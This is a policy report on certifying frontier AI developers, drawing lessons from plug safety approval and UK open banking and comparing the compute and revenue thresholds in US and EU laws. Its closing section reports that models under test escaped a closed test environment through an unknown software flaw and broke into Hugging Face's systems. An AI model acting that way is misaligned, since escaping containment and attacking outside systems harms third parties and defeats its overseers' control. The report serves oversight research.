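# Certifying frontier AI developers: conformance tests, scheme contracts and the law behind them

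## What certification and scheme contracts are

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, a process or an organisation meets stated requirements. Examples include the certification of electric plugs, airliners and payment terminals. A scheme is the system that produces these statements, with requirements, tests, participants and penalties governed by one rulebook. A scheme contract commits each participant to that rulebook, including the checks it must allow and the penalties it will face for a breach.

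Lawmakers and researchers are now asking whether these tools could oversee frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The question became practical in 2026, when AI agents attacked outside systems during testing and the heads of leading AI companies then committed to independent auditors (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), California enacted two laws on AI auditors that September, and in November its governor released recommendations, not yet law, for state baseline standards and mandatory independent verification.

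### The basic terms

Certifiers take their vocabulary from *Conformity assessment* (2020), by the international standards bodies ISO and the IEC. Conformity assessment is the work of showing that something meets specified requirements, and the terms for it depend on who does that work. A manufacturer that vouches for its own product issues a declaration. Only a body that is independent of the manufacturer and has no interest as a user of the product can issue a certificate. If a company hires a consultant who works on its behalf and under its control, ISO and the IEC count the work as the company's own, so it is not certification. Regulators and large buyers have a user's interest in the product, so their checks are neither declaration nor certification, and the vocabulary has no word for the statement they issue.

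A certificate needs evidence, which mostly comes from conformance tests and audits. A conformance test is a defined procedure, with a pass criterion, for checking whether something meets one stated requirement. In an audit, which is broader, the auditor collects information about a product, process or management system and judges how far it meets requirements set beforehand. Some audits produce only a report, without a certificate. ISO/IEC defines "testing" more loosely than conformance testing, as determining a characteristic by following a procedure, with no pass criterion required. An AI evaluation that reports a score therefore counts as testing even if nobody has decided which score is good enough.

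Accreditation provides a check on certifiers. It is official recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial and works consistently. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service grants it. *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), by the Certification Working Group, an international group of academics and industry experts, lists that service among the bodies whose approval a certifier will typically need. An accreditation body can draw its authority from government, contracts, market acceptance or a scheme owner.

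The scheme owner writes and maintains the rulebook. It may be a public authority, a trade association or the certifier itself, and it need not run the scheme from day to day. ISO/IEC distinguish a scheme's members, who help write or approve the rules, from its participants, who only operate under them.

According to ISO/IEC, the assurance a certificate conveys is not in itself a contractual or other legal guarantee. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, but any further penalty has to come from a statute or a contract. Under a scheme contract, the participant agrees in advance to inspections, to the conditions for keeping the certificate and to the consequences of losing it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to building schemes, has sections on licensing the use of a certificate, handling complaints and appeals, and closing a scheme down.

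### A plug, from requirement to certificate

The three-pin plug on a British kettle goes through this whole process. The original version of *The Plugs and Sockets etc. (Safety) Regulations 1994* bars anyone from supplying such a plug for domestic use unless a "notified body" has approved its type. A notified body is an examiner whose competence a government has formally recognised. The regulations leave the design of a safe plug almost entirely to BS 1363, a British Standards Institution (BSI) specification.

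Before approving a type of plug, the examiner must be satisfied that plugs of that type conform to BS 1363 and must find, by inspecting or testing samples, that the manufacturer can reasonably be expected to go on making them that way. BS 1363 lets a plug pass on a successful re-test after a sample has failed, but the regulations are stricter and disregard the re-test. They are looser than the standard on design, since an examiner may approve an unconventional construction if it gives an equivalent level of safety.

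BSI's *Kitemark Certificate* (2022) for King-Cord, a manufacturer in Shenzhen, is an example of what certification produces. The Kitemark is BSI's own safety mark. Eleven numbered test reports support the approval of a single plug type, the KC-036, and the certificate also specifies which cords and fuses a manufacturer may combine with King-Cord's plugs. BSI tests dimensions and markings as well as electrical and mechanical performance. The certificate gives King-Cord the approval required by the 1994 regulations and also licenses it to use the Kitemark on BSI's terms and conditions, which BSI may update. If King-Cord breaches either the regulations or the contract, it breaches a condition of its approval.

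The regulations limit an approval to seven years and require the manufacturer to tell the examiner about changes to the plug. King-Cord's certificate, reissued in September 2022, ran to May 2025. Before cancelling an approval, an examiner in the United Kingdom must give written reasons and allow 28 days for a reply. After issuing a certificate, a certifier also carries out surveillance, which means checking that the certificate still holds. BSI tells distributors that its assessors return to licensees' premises about every two years. It also contrasts the Kitemark with the CE mark, which it describes as a manufacturer's claim that nobody else has to verify. BSI sells Kitemarks, so the comparison is partly a sales pitch.

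The rules in this example change at different speeds. The regulations date from 1994 and name the 1984 edition of BS 1363, while King-Cord's plugs conform to the 2016 edition as amended in 2018. Parliament did not have to legislate again, because a revised standard counts once the responsible minister approves it. BSI can revise its contract terms without the minister's approval.

### Products, processes and organisations

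King-Cord's certificate covers a product. Certifiers also examine processes, such as a method of sterilising instruments, and whole organisations, usually by assessing the management system a company uses to control its work. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former international association of accreditation bodies, gives familiar examples of management-system standards: ISO 9001 for quality, ISO 14001 for environmental management, and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. A management-system certificate shows that the company has a working system for catching and correcting its mistakes, which is why BSI often requires ISO 9001 certification before it will consider a product for the Kitemark. The certificate does not show that any particular product is safe.

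For a frontier developer, the product would be a model, or a model together with the software around it. A process might be the procedure for testing a model before release. Certifying the organisation would mean checking things like who can halt a release and how the company guards its models against theft. A model might pass every test while its developer runs a more dangerous one internally and never puts it on sale, so a product certificate would not show that the developer is safe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that examiners should look at the whole company, since harm can arise from a model that no outsider ever uses.

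In 2024, however, the Certification Working Group found that the emerging management standards for AI dealt with how a company makes and carries out decisions but gave no clear direction on whether those decisions should aim at safety, efficiency or profit. A company could presumably be certified to such a standard and still aim at the wrong thing. An organisational certificate therefore seems worth having only if the standard behind it sets substantive requirements about risk.

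### Four layers

The plug shows four layers of rules at work:

- Legislation creates the duty, here the ban on supplying an unapproved plug.
- Standards state what meets the duty.
- Conformance tests produce the evidence that a particular plug, or a particular model, does meet it.
- Contract binds the participants to rules that can change faster than statutes, and supplies penalties that the certificate alone does not carry.

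*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides the layers differently, into laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and a certification ecosystem. The procedures and tools both belong to the test layer above. The framework has no separate layer for contracts, which leaves open what binds a developer to the rules where no statute does.

### Frontier developers and two difficulties

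Statutes usually define a frontier developer by the computing power it uses in training, its revenue, or both. Researchers often prefer a relative measure. Brundage and colleagues, for example, count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Either definition covers few developers, and they differ from plug manufacturers in two ways that matter for certification.

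The first is that nobody can read how a large model works. It consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and no engineer can tell from them what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried. An examiner can measure the pins on a few plugs and let those samples stand for the rest, because the factory makes every plug to the same design. Copies of a model are identical too, but the requests people make of it vary without limit, and a model that passes on ten thousand of them may still fail the next one.

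The difficulty of interpreting a model is a separate problem from secrecy. Brundage and colleagues complain that outsiders cannot see how developers build, evaluate and safeguard their systems. A law or a contract can solve much of that problem by giving an examiner access. Access would not let the examiner interpret the model, though, since the developer's own engineers have full access and cannot interpret it either.

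The other difficulty is that there are so few firms. If BSI withdrew King-Cord's certificate, kettle makers could still get plugs from other suppliers. Withdrawing a frontier developer's certificate could cut off a large share of the AI supply, along with every business built on it. The certifier also has reason to hesitate, because a lost client may be hard to replace. A similar pressure already seems to affect AI evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind one of the state's two new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit they are careful because they want the companies to let them back in. Having so few firms also makes it harder to maintain ISO/IEC's distinction between members and participants, since the firms that know enough to help write the rules are largely the ones that would have to obey them.

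### How AI policy's words fit the layers

People who write about AI policy mostly talk about audits, independent verification organisations (IVOs) and self-regulatory organisations (SROs), and seldom mention scheme contracts. The table gives a rough translation.

| Term in AI policy | Nearest term in certification | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer's own statement, closest to a declaration | A voluntary stand-in for standards |
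| AI audit | Audit, with or without a certificate | Tests |
| IVO | A potential certifier with official recognition | Tests, on a footing in legislation |
| "Auditor of auditors" | Accreditation body | Legislation and standards |
| SRO | Scheme owner with powers of enforcement | Standards and contract |

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. SB 53, a 2025 California law, already requires certain frontier developers to write and publish one, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

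"Audit" is the broadest of these words. As Brundage and colleagues use it, an auditor has deep access to non-public information, and both checks a developer's safety and security claims and judges its practices against relevant standards. California's definition is narrower. Under the act in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), one of the two September laws, a "covered" audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

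The same act creates IVOs, which are AI auditors that a state agency has designated for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Designation therefore works much like accreditation, with the state as the accreditation body. An IVO is not yet a certifier, because the act provides for no certificate and does not require any developer to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the act is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The word "verification" is also imprecise here. ISO/IEC use it for confirming claims about things that have already happened, and use "validation" for claims about future use, which is closer to what assessing a model's risks involves.

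From January 2029, California's other law, AB 1405, will bar anyone in the state from selling or conducting a covered audit without registering, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Registered auditors must meet independence rules and may not evaluate their own earlier work. But an auditor registers largely by describing its own services, qualifications and procedures, which is much less than accreditation. Brundage and colleagues want a stronger check, an "auditor of auditors" that works to government-approved standards and can revoke an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

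Self-regulatory organizations (SROs) come closest to the contract layer. An SRO is an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision, as FINRA does for American stockbrokers. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes AI executives endorsing a federal vision of industry self-regulation in late September 2026. Such self-regulation would not amount to an SRO without a supervising agency and the power to enforce rules against members.

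Nearly all contracts in AI auditing are private agreements between one developer and one examiner. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically give outsiders non-public access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A scheme contract would put every developer on the same published terms, so no developer could negotiate separately over what the examiner may look at or report.

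## How law, standard, test and contract fit together

Open banking lets customers give another company access to their bank account, so that a budgeting app can read their transactions or a shop can take a payment without a card. The company's software connects to the bank through an application programming interface (API), which defines the requests the software can send and the form of each answer. In 2017 Britain's competition regulator ordered nine large banks to build these APIs to a common design. Like frontier AI developers, the banks were few, and the public record shows which ones fell short and how the regulator responded.

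### The order and the payments law

The government first tried a voluntary scheme called Midata, which began in 2011. Banks let customers download their transactions and upload them to price-comparison sites. Brown, in *The UK's Midata and Open Banking programmes*, calls it ineffective, and the regulator found that very few people used it. In theory, banks had a commercial reason to share their data, because they could become the platform on which other firms built services. Brown finds that this was not enough to make British banks do so without compulsion.

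The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) then made *The Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017*. It gave the nine banks two weeks to set up and fund a body to write common standards, if they had not already done so, and set 13 January 2018 as the date for opening customers' accounts to third parties. The CMA left the technical detail to the industry, as Out-Law's *CMA order puts onus on industry to set detail of open banking* reported. But it listed what the standards had to cover, including data formats, security, a way of approving third parties and redress for customers.

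The order also required the nine rivals to appoint an Implementation Trustee, because they might never have finished writing a single standard on their own. The Trustee had to be independent and acceptable to the CMA, and the rivals had to follow the Trustee's written directions. According to Brown, the Trustee's job was to look for consensus and to impose a decision where there was none.

Third parties' right of access comes from a separate law, the Payment Services Regulations 2017, which put the EU directive PSD2 into British law. The CMA's *Roadmap Completion Decision* (2023) explains that the regulations entitle any regulated third party to access a customer's online payment account if the customer explicitly consents. Every account provider must honour this right, whereas the order bound only the nine banks. Article 14 of the order requires those nine to give access "in accordance with"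 the common standard, so a bank that departs from the standard also breaks the order.

### The standards

The banks set up a body called Open Banking Limited. Brown lists five parts of its standard: the API specifications, a security profile, customer experience guidelines, operational benchmarks, and a standard for open data such as branch locations and prices.

The security profile sets out how the bank, the customer and the third party prove who they are and what the customer has agreed to. Open Banking Limited largely adopted the Financial-grade API (FAPI) profile of the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity. Its version departed from FAPI in places so that all nine banks could launch, according to Heenan (2019), who worked on the test software. In August 2018 a technical committee at Open Banking Limited decided to switch to FAPI itself, but more than a year later several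 banks still could not support it.

This problem comes from having few participants. A scheme with hundreds can set a demanding standard and proceed without the slowest. Here the law required all nine to take part, so the weakest systems among them helped determine the first version of the standard.

### The tests and the certificate

Open Banking Limited wrote software to test conformance and gave it away. Its *Conformance Certification Service Overview* (2019) describes the procedure. A bank configures the tool, runs it against its live interface and gets a pass or a fail on each test. The bank then sends the results to Open Banking Limited, which reviews them and the choice of tests before publishing a certificate. Each certificate for the interface's functions cost £1,000.

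Open Banking Limited donated its test suite for the security profile to the OpenID Foundation, which now runs the certification. The OpenID Foundation calls this self-certification. The name fits because the bank runs the tests and, for Open Banking Limited's own certificates, also decides which brands and functions they cover. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, this is closer to a manufacturer's declaration, checked by somebody else, than to BSI's certificate for a plug.

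One part of the standard, the customer experience guidelines, was hard to test automatically. To show that it followed them, a bank submitted a completed checklist and videos of the screens a customer would see, and the Trustee's office judged them by hand. Open Banking Limited charged more for this because the judgement was subjective.

Unlike a plug, a bank's interface did not need a certificate before it went live. The earliest bank result in Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Security Profile Conformance* dates from 23 February 2018, almost six weeks after the deadline for opening accounts to third parties. Payments law required banks to keep a fallback route for third parties unless the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) exempted them, and the certificate mattered mainly as evidence for that exemption. Open Banking's *Security Conformance Tool* says only that a regulator "may" take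 the certificate into consideration.

Banks could also get certificates despite some failures. Nationwide, Lloyds and Barclays each obtained a certificate with one failed test on it, based on results they submitted in 2019. In 2018 Nationwide had passed while its platform still accepted two old versions of the encryption protocol TLS, which the bank attributed to "limitations in customer base". Barclays got a provisional result that year after agreeing with Open Banking Limited that a piece of missing data was "not a breaking defect". But the faults were published beside each bank's name, so a company about to connect could see what to expect.

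### The directory and the terms of taking part

Third parties had to qualify too. The order called for a whitelist of approved companies, which Open Banking Limited keeps under the name "the Directory". Companies that read account data also need authorisation from the FCA. Brown cites a review that lists this requirement among the main reasons the security arrangements worked. The CMA's *Report of the Open Banking Lessons Learned Review* counts more than 300 providers in the Directory.

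Contracts mattered less here than they would in most schemes. The banks had an agreement with the Trustee, called the Mandate, and accepted terms when they requested a certificate, which Open Banking Limited could revoke at its absolute discretion. But the duties to pay for the scheme, hand over information and obey the Trustee all came from the order. A scheme without such an order, like those of the card networks, has to put these duties in its contracts.

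### Who enforced, how late and at what cost

When a bank fell behind, the CMA dealt with it. Before the January 2018 deadline, six of the nine admitted that they would miss it for some of the data. The CMA issued each of them with directions, which are legally binding instructions, setting a new timetable and requiring progress reports. In April 2019 it issued directions to five banks over app-to-app redirection, which takes a customer from a third party's app straight to the bank's own app to approve a request. The banks that were furthest behind had to hire outside professionals to check their plans. The CMA's *Retail banking market investigation* records when it lifted each set of directions:

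| Bank | Account data, due January 2018 | App-to-app redirection |
|---|---|---|
| RBS (now NatWest Group) | February 2018 | no directions |
| Nationwide | March 2018 | no directions |
| HSBC | June 2018 | August 2020 |
| Barclays | July 2018 | no directions |
| Bank of Ireland | December 2018 | June 2023 |
| Santander | September 2021 | November 2019 |
| Lloyds | no directions | August 2019 |
| Danske | no directions | October 2019 |

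All nine banks fell behind at some point. Allied Irish is the only one missing from the table, and it received a letter from the CMA in 2023 about a later delay. Santander's long delay on account data concerned a subsidiary, Cater Allen. The CMA's record contains directions and letters but no fines, and the CMA usually lifted directions once the Trustee confirmed that the bank now complied.

The CMA declared the programme "substantially complete" in January 2023, when six banks had finished and three had not. Full completion came in September 2024, according to PYMNTS's *UK Banks Complete 'Roadmap for Open Banking'*. The CMA added requirements along the way, including a new type of recurring payment in 2021, so not all of those years count as lateness.

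Brown gives Open Banking Limited's direct budget as £47.6 million in 2019 and £32.7 million in 2020. The banks funded this budget and also lent staff. The figures exclude what each bank spent on its own systems, which was probably much more.

Brown counted 198 non-bank providers in open banking in October 2021, about 60% of which mainly offered something other than traditional banking services. Open Banking Limited (2023), which is not a neutral source, reported more than 7 million users and claimed a contribution of over £4 billion to the economy. That is roughly a tenth of the British population, a large number for a service that the voluntary scheme had failed to get going, but far fewer than some had expected. SCL's *CMA announces next steps on future oversight of Open Banking* repeated an estimate that 60% of the population would be using open banking payments by September 2023.

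The scheme's management failed as well. After staff complained of bullying, an independent report in 2021 found that the Trustee had too much power and conflicting jobs, since he both ran Open Banking Limited and supervised it. He resigned, and the CMA's *Agreed Arrangements* (2022) then required at least two independent directors on the board and let the CMA observe board meetings. The banks could see the finances but had no vote on them.

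### One requirement through all four layers

When a customer approves a request for access, the bank issues an authorisation code, which the third party's software exchanges for a longer-lasting pass to the account. The code should work only once, because otherwise somebody who intercepts it may be able to reuse it.

The order requires the standards to include security standards for authorisation and authentication, but it does not mention codes. The security profile turns this requirement into detailed rules for software, including that a code expires on first use. A tester can check that rule by presenting a used code and seeing whether the bank refuses it. At Lloyds, codes lasted five minutes and still worked after somebody had used them. Open Banking Limited published this fault with a planned repair date of 4 February 2019.

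The terms of participation covered matters the test could not check. The Directory and the FCA's authorisation gave some assurance about the company at the other end of the connection, and the terms of the certificate required a bank to report anything it had submitted that proved inaccurate. If Lloyds had refused to repair the fault, Open Banking Limited could have withheld or revoked a certificate, but Lloyds could have managed without one. Only the CMA, whose order made the standard binding, could have compelled the repair.

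As with the plug, the standard could change without a change in the law. In 2018 a technical committee decided to replace the whole security profile, and the CMA did not have to rewrite Article 14.

### How the European rules divided the work

The EU started from the same directive but divided the work differently, across three levels described in *Implementing Interoperability* (Divissenko and D'Amico, 2025). PSD2 gave third parties their right of access. Regulatory technical standards, binding rules drafted by the European Banking Authority and adopted by the European Commission, set minimum functions for the interface, such as identifying the third party and protecting the data. The Commission left the technical design to industry because it did not want to hold back innovation.

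Industry produced several interface standards. About twenty-five institutions in the Berlin Group wrote one of the most common, and Spain, Italy and France had national ones. A third party had to build a separate connection to every bank, and interfaces differed even between banks that claimed to follow the same standard. Divissenko and D'Amico blame weak incentives for banks, weak enforcement and unclear requirements. When the Commission came to revise the rules, it judged that moving everybody to one standard would cost too much. It instead proposed better enforcement, with a list of prohibited obstacles such as extra steps in the customer's journey.

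Many in the industry say the problem was not the lack of a single standard but that banks implemented the existing standards badly. Some also warn that under a single standard, banks would refuse to add a feature until the standard included it. The British record gives the first view some support, since the nine banks had one standard and still fell behind. But Britain also had shared tests to show where each bank stood, a Trustee whose job was to chase the nine named firms, and a regulator that could give them orders. The comparison is imperfect, because a single standard is much easier to agree on in one country with a concentrated banking market. Still, it seems to matter that somebody in Britain had the job of turning a general legal duty into a working interface.

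Agarwal and Nene see a similar gap in AI law. They point out that rules like the EU's AI Act may require a fairness assessment without specifying the method or benchmark.

### A frontier duty through the same layers

Suppose a law requires frontier developers to protect their models' weights from theft and forbids them to deploy a model above a stated level of risk. The weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

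The first duty translates fairly well into law, standard, test and contract. The law would specify what kind of attacker the developer must withstand, since defences that stop a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service. A standard would turn that into controls on who can reach the weights, where copies may be kept and how much data can leave the servers. Many of these controls have a correct response, as the authorisation code does. If an account without permission requests the weights, the system must refuse, and a certifier can test this by making the request. A contract would give the certifier access to the data centre and require the developer to report break-ins.

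Conformance tests for frontier developers would have the same limit as those in open banking. Passing the security suite showed that a bank followed the profile, but the bank could still fall to an attack that the profile's writers had not foreseen. Two features of the British scheme would also have to change. Publishing an unrepaired fault under the firm's name, as happened to Lloyds, would be reckless if the fault exposed a model's weights. Letting banks run their own tests was acceptable partly because third parties depended on the interfaces and would notice when one failed. A frontier developer's customers cannot tell whether its weights are badly guarded, so an outsider would have to run the tests.

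No standard can specify the second duty precisely enough for a test to settle whether a model meets it. The specification for a bank's interface defines the correct answer to each request, and the test compares the interface's answer with it. A safe model can't be specified this way, because whether an answer about a virus is dangerous depends on who is asking, what they already know and what else the model has told them. Testers can measure how often a model gives worrying answers to a sample of questions, but the law in this example limits risk, meaning the chance of harm in the world. To work out that risk from the test results, somebody has to estimate how many people would misuse the model, how persistent they would be and how much its answers would help them. Both the resulting risk figure and the pass mark are therefore judgements. The same difficulty arose in drafting the EU's code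 of practice for general-purpose AI.

The closest parallel in open banking is the customer experience review, in which a person watched the videos and decided. That was easier because a bank has few enough screens for the reviewer to look at all of them.

If the pass mark is a judgement, it matters who makes it. In *New rules?*, a study of British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Smakman (2024) conclude that regulators and independent bodies should lead the development of assurance methods, because regulated firms may game them. Open banking relaxed its first security profile so that nine banks could pass and tightened it later, apparently without great harm. If a scheme owner did the same with a risk limit, the limit would end up at whatever level of risk the developers' current models already posed.

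The CMA's approach to enforcement would also work badly for frontier AI. The banks had to open up access, so if one was late, the CMA could set a new timetable while customers waited. A frontier developer would have to hold back models that are too dangerous and keep its weights secure, and a new timetable can't undo the harm from a deployed model or recover stolen weights. The check would therefore have to come before release, as it does with plugs, and somebody would need the power to block it.

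## Deciding which firms and which objects are covered

Before a pre-release check can take place, somebody has to decide which developers must undergo it and whether the examiner will look at a model, a set of procedures, a whole company or the place where the company keeps its models.

### Training compute and revenue

Laws on frontier AI usually set their scope first by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators use compute as a stand-in for danger because nobody can measure directly how dangerous a model is, and bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion). The total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning.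 Any company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer.

New York and Illinois use the same figure. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth as much, according to Mondaq's comparison of the laws. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, a threshold meant for frontier models will soon cover many models well behind the frontier.

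The three states then use revenue to decide which companies carry the heavier duties. A "large" frontier developer is one that had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York first defined this group by compute and later switched to California's test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that, to meet opponents' objections, SB 53's authors raised California's threshold from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

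Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to risk because a company can build a powerful model before it has sold anything.

### The tiers in the federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, adds a test of spending. It has three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or begun to.
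- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

Research and development spending is counted over the previous 36 months and includes spending by affiliates. Firms in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. An earlier draft set a single threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to research and development spending would spare smaller innovators.

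The bill was still in committee in mid-September 2026, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If Congress passed it, it would override much of the three state laws, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names as the bill's targets.

### One developer under each set of rules

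Suppose a developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It earned $800 million last year and less in each of the two years before, and it spent $4 billion on AI development over those three years. The table shows how it would be classified. The Illinois entries come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, with start dates from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

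| Rules | Where the developer falls | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 30 times the compute threshold | The Act's stricter rules for general-purpose models |
| California | Large frontier developer | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a transparency report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; report serious incidents within 15 days |
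| New York, from 2027 | Large frontier developer | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report serious incidents |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Large frontier developer | Much as in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents; file a disclosure statement and pay a fee; from 2028, have the framework in place and undergo a yearly independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large frontier developer, the middle tier | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements; undergo a yearly independent audit; publish transparency reports; summarise risks from internal use; register and pay a fee; report serious incidents within 72 hours |

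The results look alike, but under the federal tiers a very large developer must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework is good enough. The developer in the example needs only an auditor to check whether it follows its framework, so it could pass every audit with a weak framework that met the federal minimum.

If the developer's revenue were $400 million, it would no longer count as large in any of the three states and would not have to write a framework there. Its federal position would stay the same. If it had earned only $40 million over the three years, it would also leave the federal middle tier, despite having spent $4 billion. The transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model, so a developer with almost no sales that kept its model for its own use would publish nothing about it. It would still have to report serious incidents, and the government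 could still issue an emergency order against it.

If the developer spent $4 billion a year, it would reach the $10 billion spending threshold in a little over two years, but it would stay out of the highest tier until its revenue passed $5 billion. For a scheme concerned with catastrophic risk, requiring either high spending or high revenue, rather than both, seems safer because spending better indicates what a company can build. The compute test would still exclude companies that spend heavily on other kinds of AI.

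The thresholds will also become outdated. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the federal thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. If better methods let somebody build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could extend the law to it. California has its Department of Technology review the definitions every year and recommend changes in either direction, but only the legislature can enact them.

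### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should select companies by their own characteristics and then regulate those companies' risky activities. Its sample rule covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing broadly capable AI. The developer in the example would probably be covered, since it spent an average of $1.3 billion a year.

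One of their arguments is that training compute has become a worse proxy for capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Models of this kind also do better with more computing power while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out.

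The operations are also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a training run that crashed halfway, and it is unclear whether the total should include that work. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what happens when a covered model helps to invent a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. They worried that states would answer such questions differently and that companies would choose whichever answer kept them just under the threshold. Illinois avoided different wording by copying California's sentence on what to count almost word for word, but that sentence does not answer these questions.

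They also argue that many risks do not belong to any one model. A foreign government might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage the systems that guard against accidents, or a company might quietly abolish the internal committee meant to stop a dangerous release. Models can also be more dangerous together than apart, as when one is a capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and another is a weak model that has that knowledge.

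Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drug. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because what a maker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous. They supervise the bank itself because a failure in its own processes can make it unsafe overnight.

Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and change the software around them, so a rule that applies to each new model must specify how much change makes a model new. A rule for companies can instead require regular reports on everything the company is training or running.

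### The case for regulating models

The best argument against a spending threshold is that a dangerous model need not come from a rich company. If it became cheap to build a model that could help make a biological weapon, a developer far below any threshold might have one. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer to it. California's legislators conceded something similar in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models may come to pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation.

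Compute also has some practical advantages. A developer can estimate the size of a training run before it begins, so it knows early whether the law will apply. SB 53 lists early notice, simplicity and whether outsiders can check who is covered among the things to consider when revising its definitions. A spending threshold is harder for outsiders to check, because they can rarely see a private company's accounts, and less simple, because somebody has to decide which costs count as AI development. The federal bill counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer just below a threshold could cross it by spending more on safety.

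Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a particular model's development, deployment or internal use in an emergency, whatever the size of its developer. The suspension would normally also cover versions made by modifying the model's weights, so the developer could not avoid it by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

A more direct rule would cover any model with a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. Outside testers could test for these abilities instead, but the law would have to give them access to the company before anyone knew whether the law covered its model.

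The American laws combine the two approaches. They use compute to identify frontier developers and money to rank them, and place most of the duties on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such a mixture a sensible intermediate step. For certification it seems better than either approach alone, because a certifier needs a continuing relationship with a company and would struggle to start afresh with every model. Developers cannot easily avoid coverage by dividing themselves into smaller companies, because the state laws and the federal bill all count affiliates. But the mixture still misses a small developer with a dangerous model that took less than 10^26 operations to train.

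### What the certificate covers

Once a scheme covers a company, its designers must still decide what the company's certificate should be about. The object could be as narrow as King-Cord's single type of plug, or much wider.

The narrowest object a certificate could cover would be a *model version*, meaning one set of weights with the software around it. Customers would most like to know about this, and an examiner can test it. But the certificate would cover only the version tested, and developers change their models often.

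A certificate for a *safety framework* would last longer, since one framework covers all of a developer's frontier models. Its value would depend on what the certifier had checked. The certifier might confirm only that the framework contains everything the law requires, or might judge whether the company follows it and whether its limits are strict enough. A reader could easily mistake a certificate that the framework is complete for one that its limits are strict enough. A framework can also leave out some risks. California requires frameworks to address internal use, but only of models above the compute threshold, so a framework may not cover a smaller model that makes a larger one more dangerous.

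Certifying the *organisation* avoids some of these gaps. Brundage and colleagues favour examining the whole company because they attribute risk to the interaction of its digital systems, computing hardware and governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan both contributed to that paper, so it is not independent support for their view. However, a certificate for a whole company is much harder to justify with evidence. Brundage and colleagues say that less demanding audits, including the best current ones, can mainly assess the properties of a particular system. They want the leading companies to move to broader assessments soon.

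The last option is *security at a site*, such as a data centre that holds model weights. Much of this can be tested, as the earlier example of an unauthorised request for weights showed, and a specialist security firm could do the work without judging the model. But the certificate would give little assurance if the developer kept another copy of the weights somewhere the examiner had not visited.

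### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026 two developers disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes both cases. At OpenAI, two or more models working together escaped a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. At least one of the models was already publicly available, and another was still in testing.

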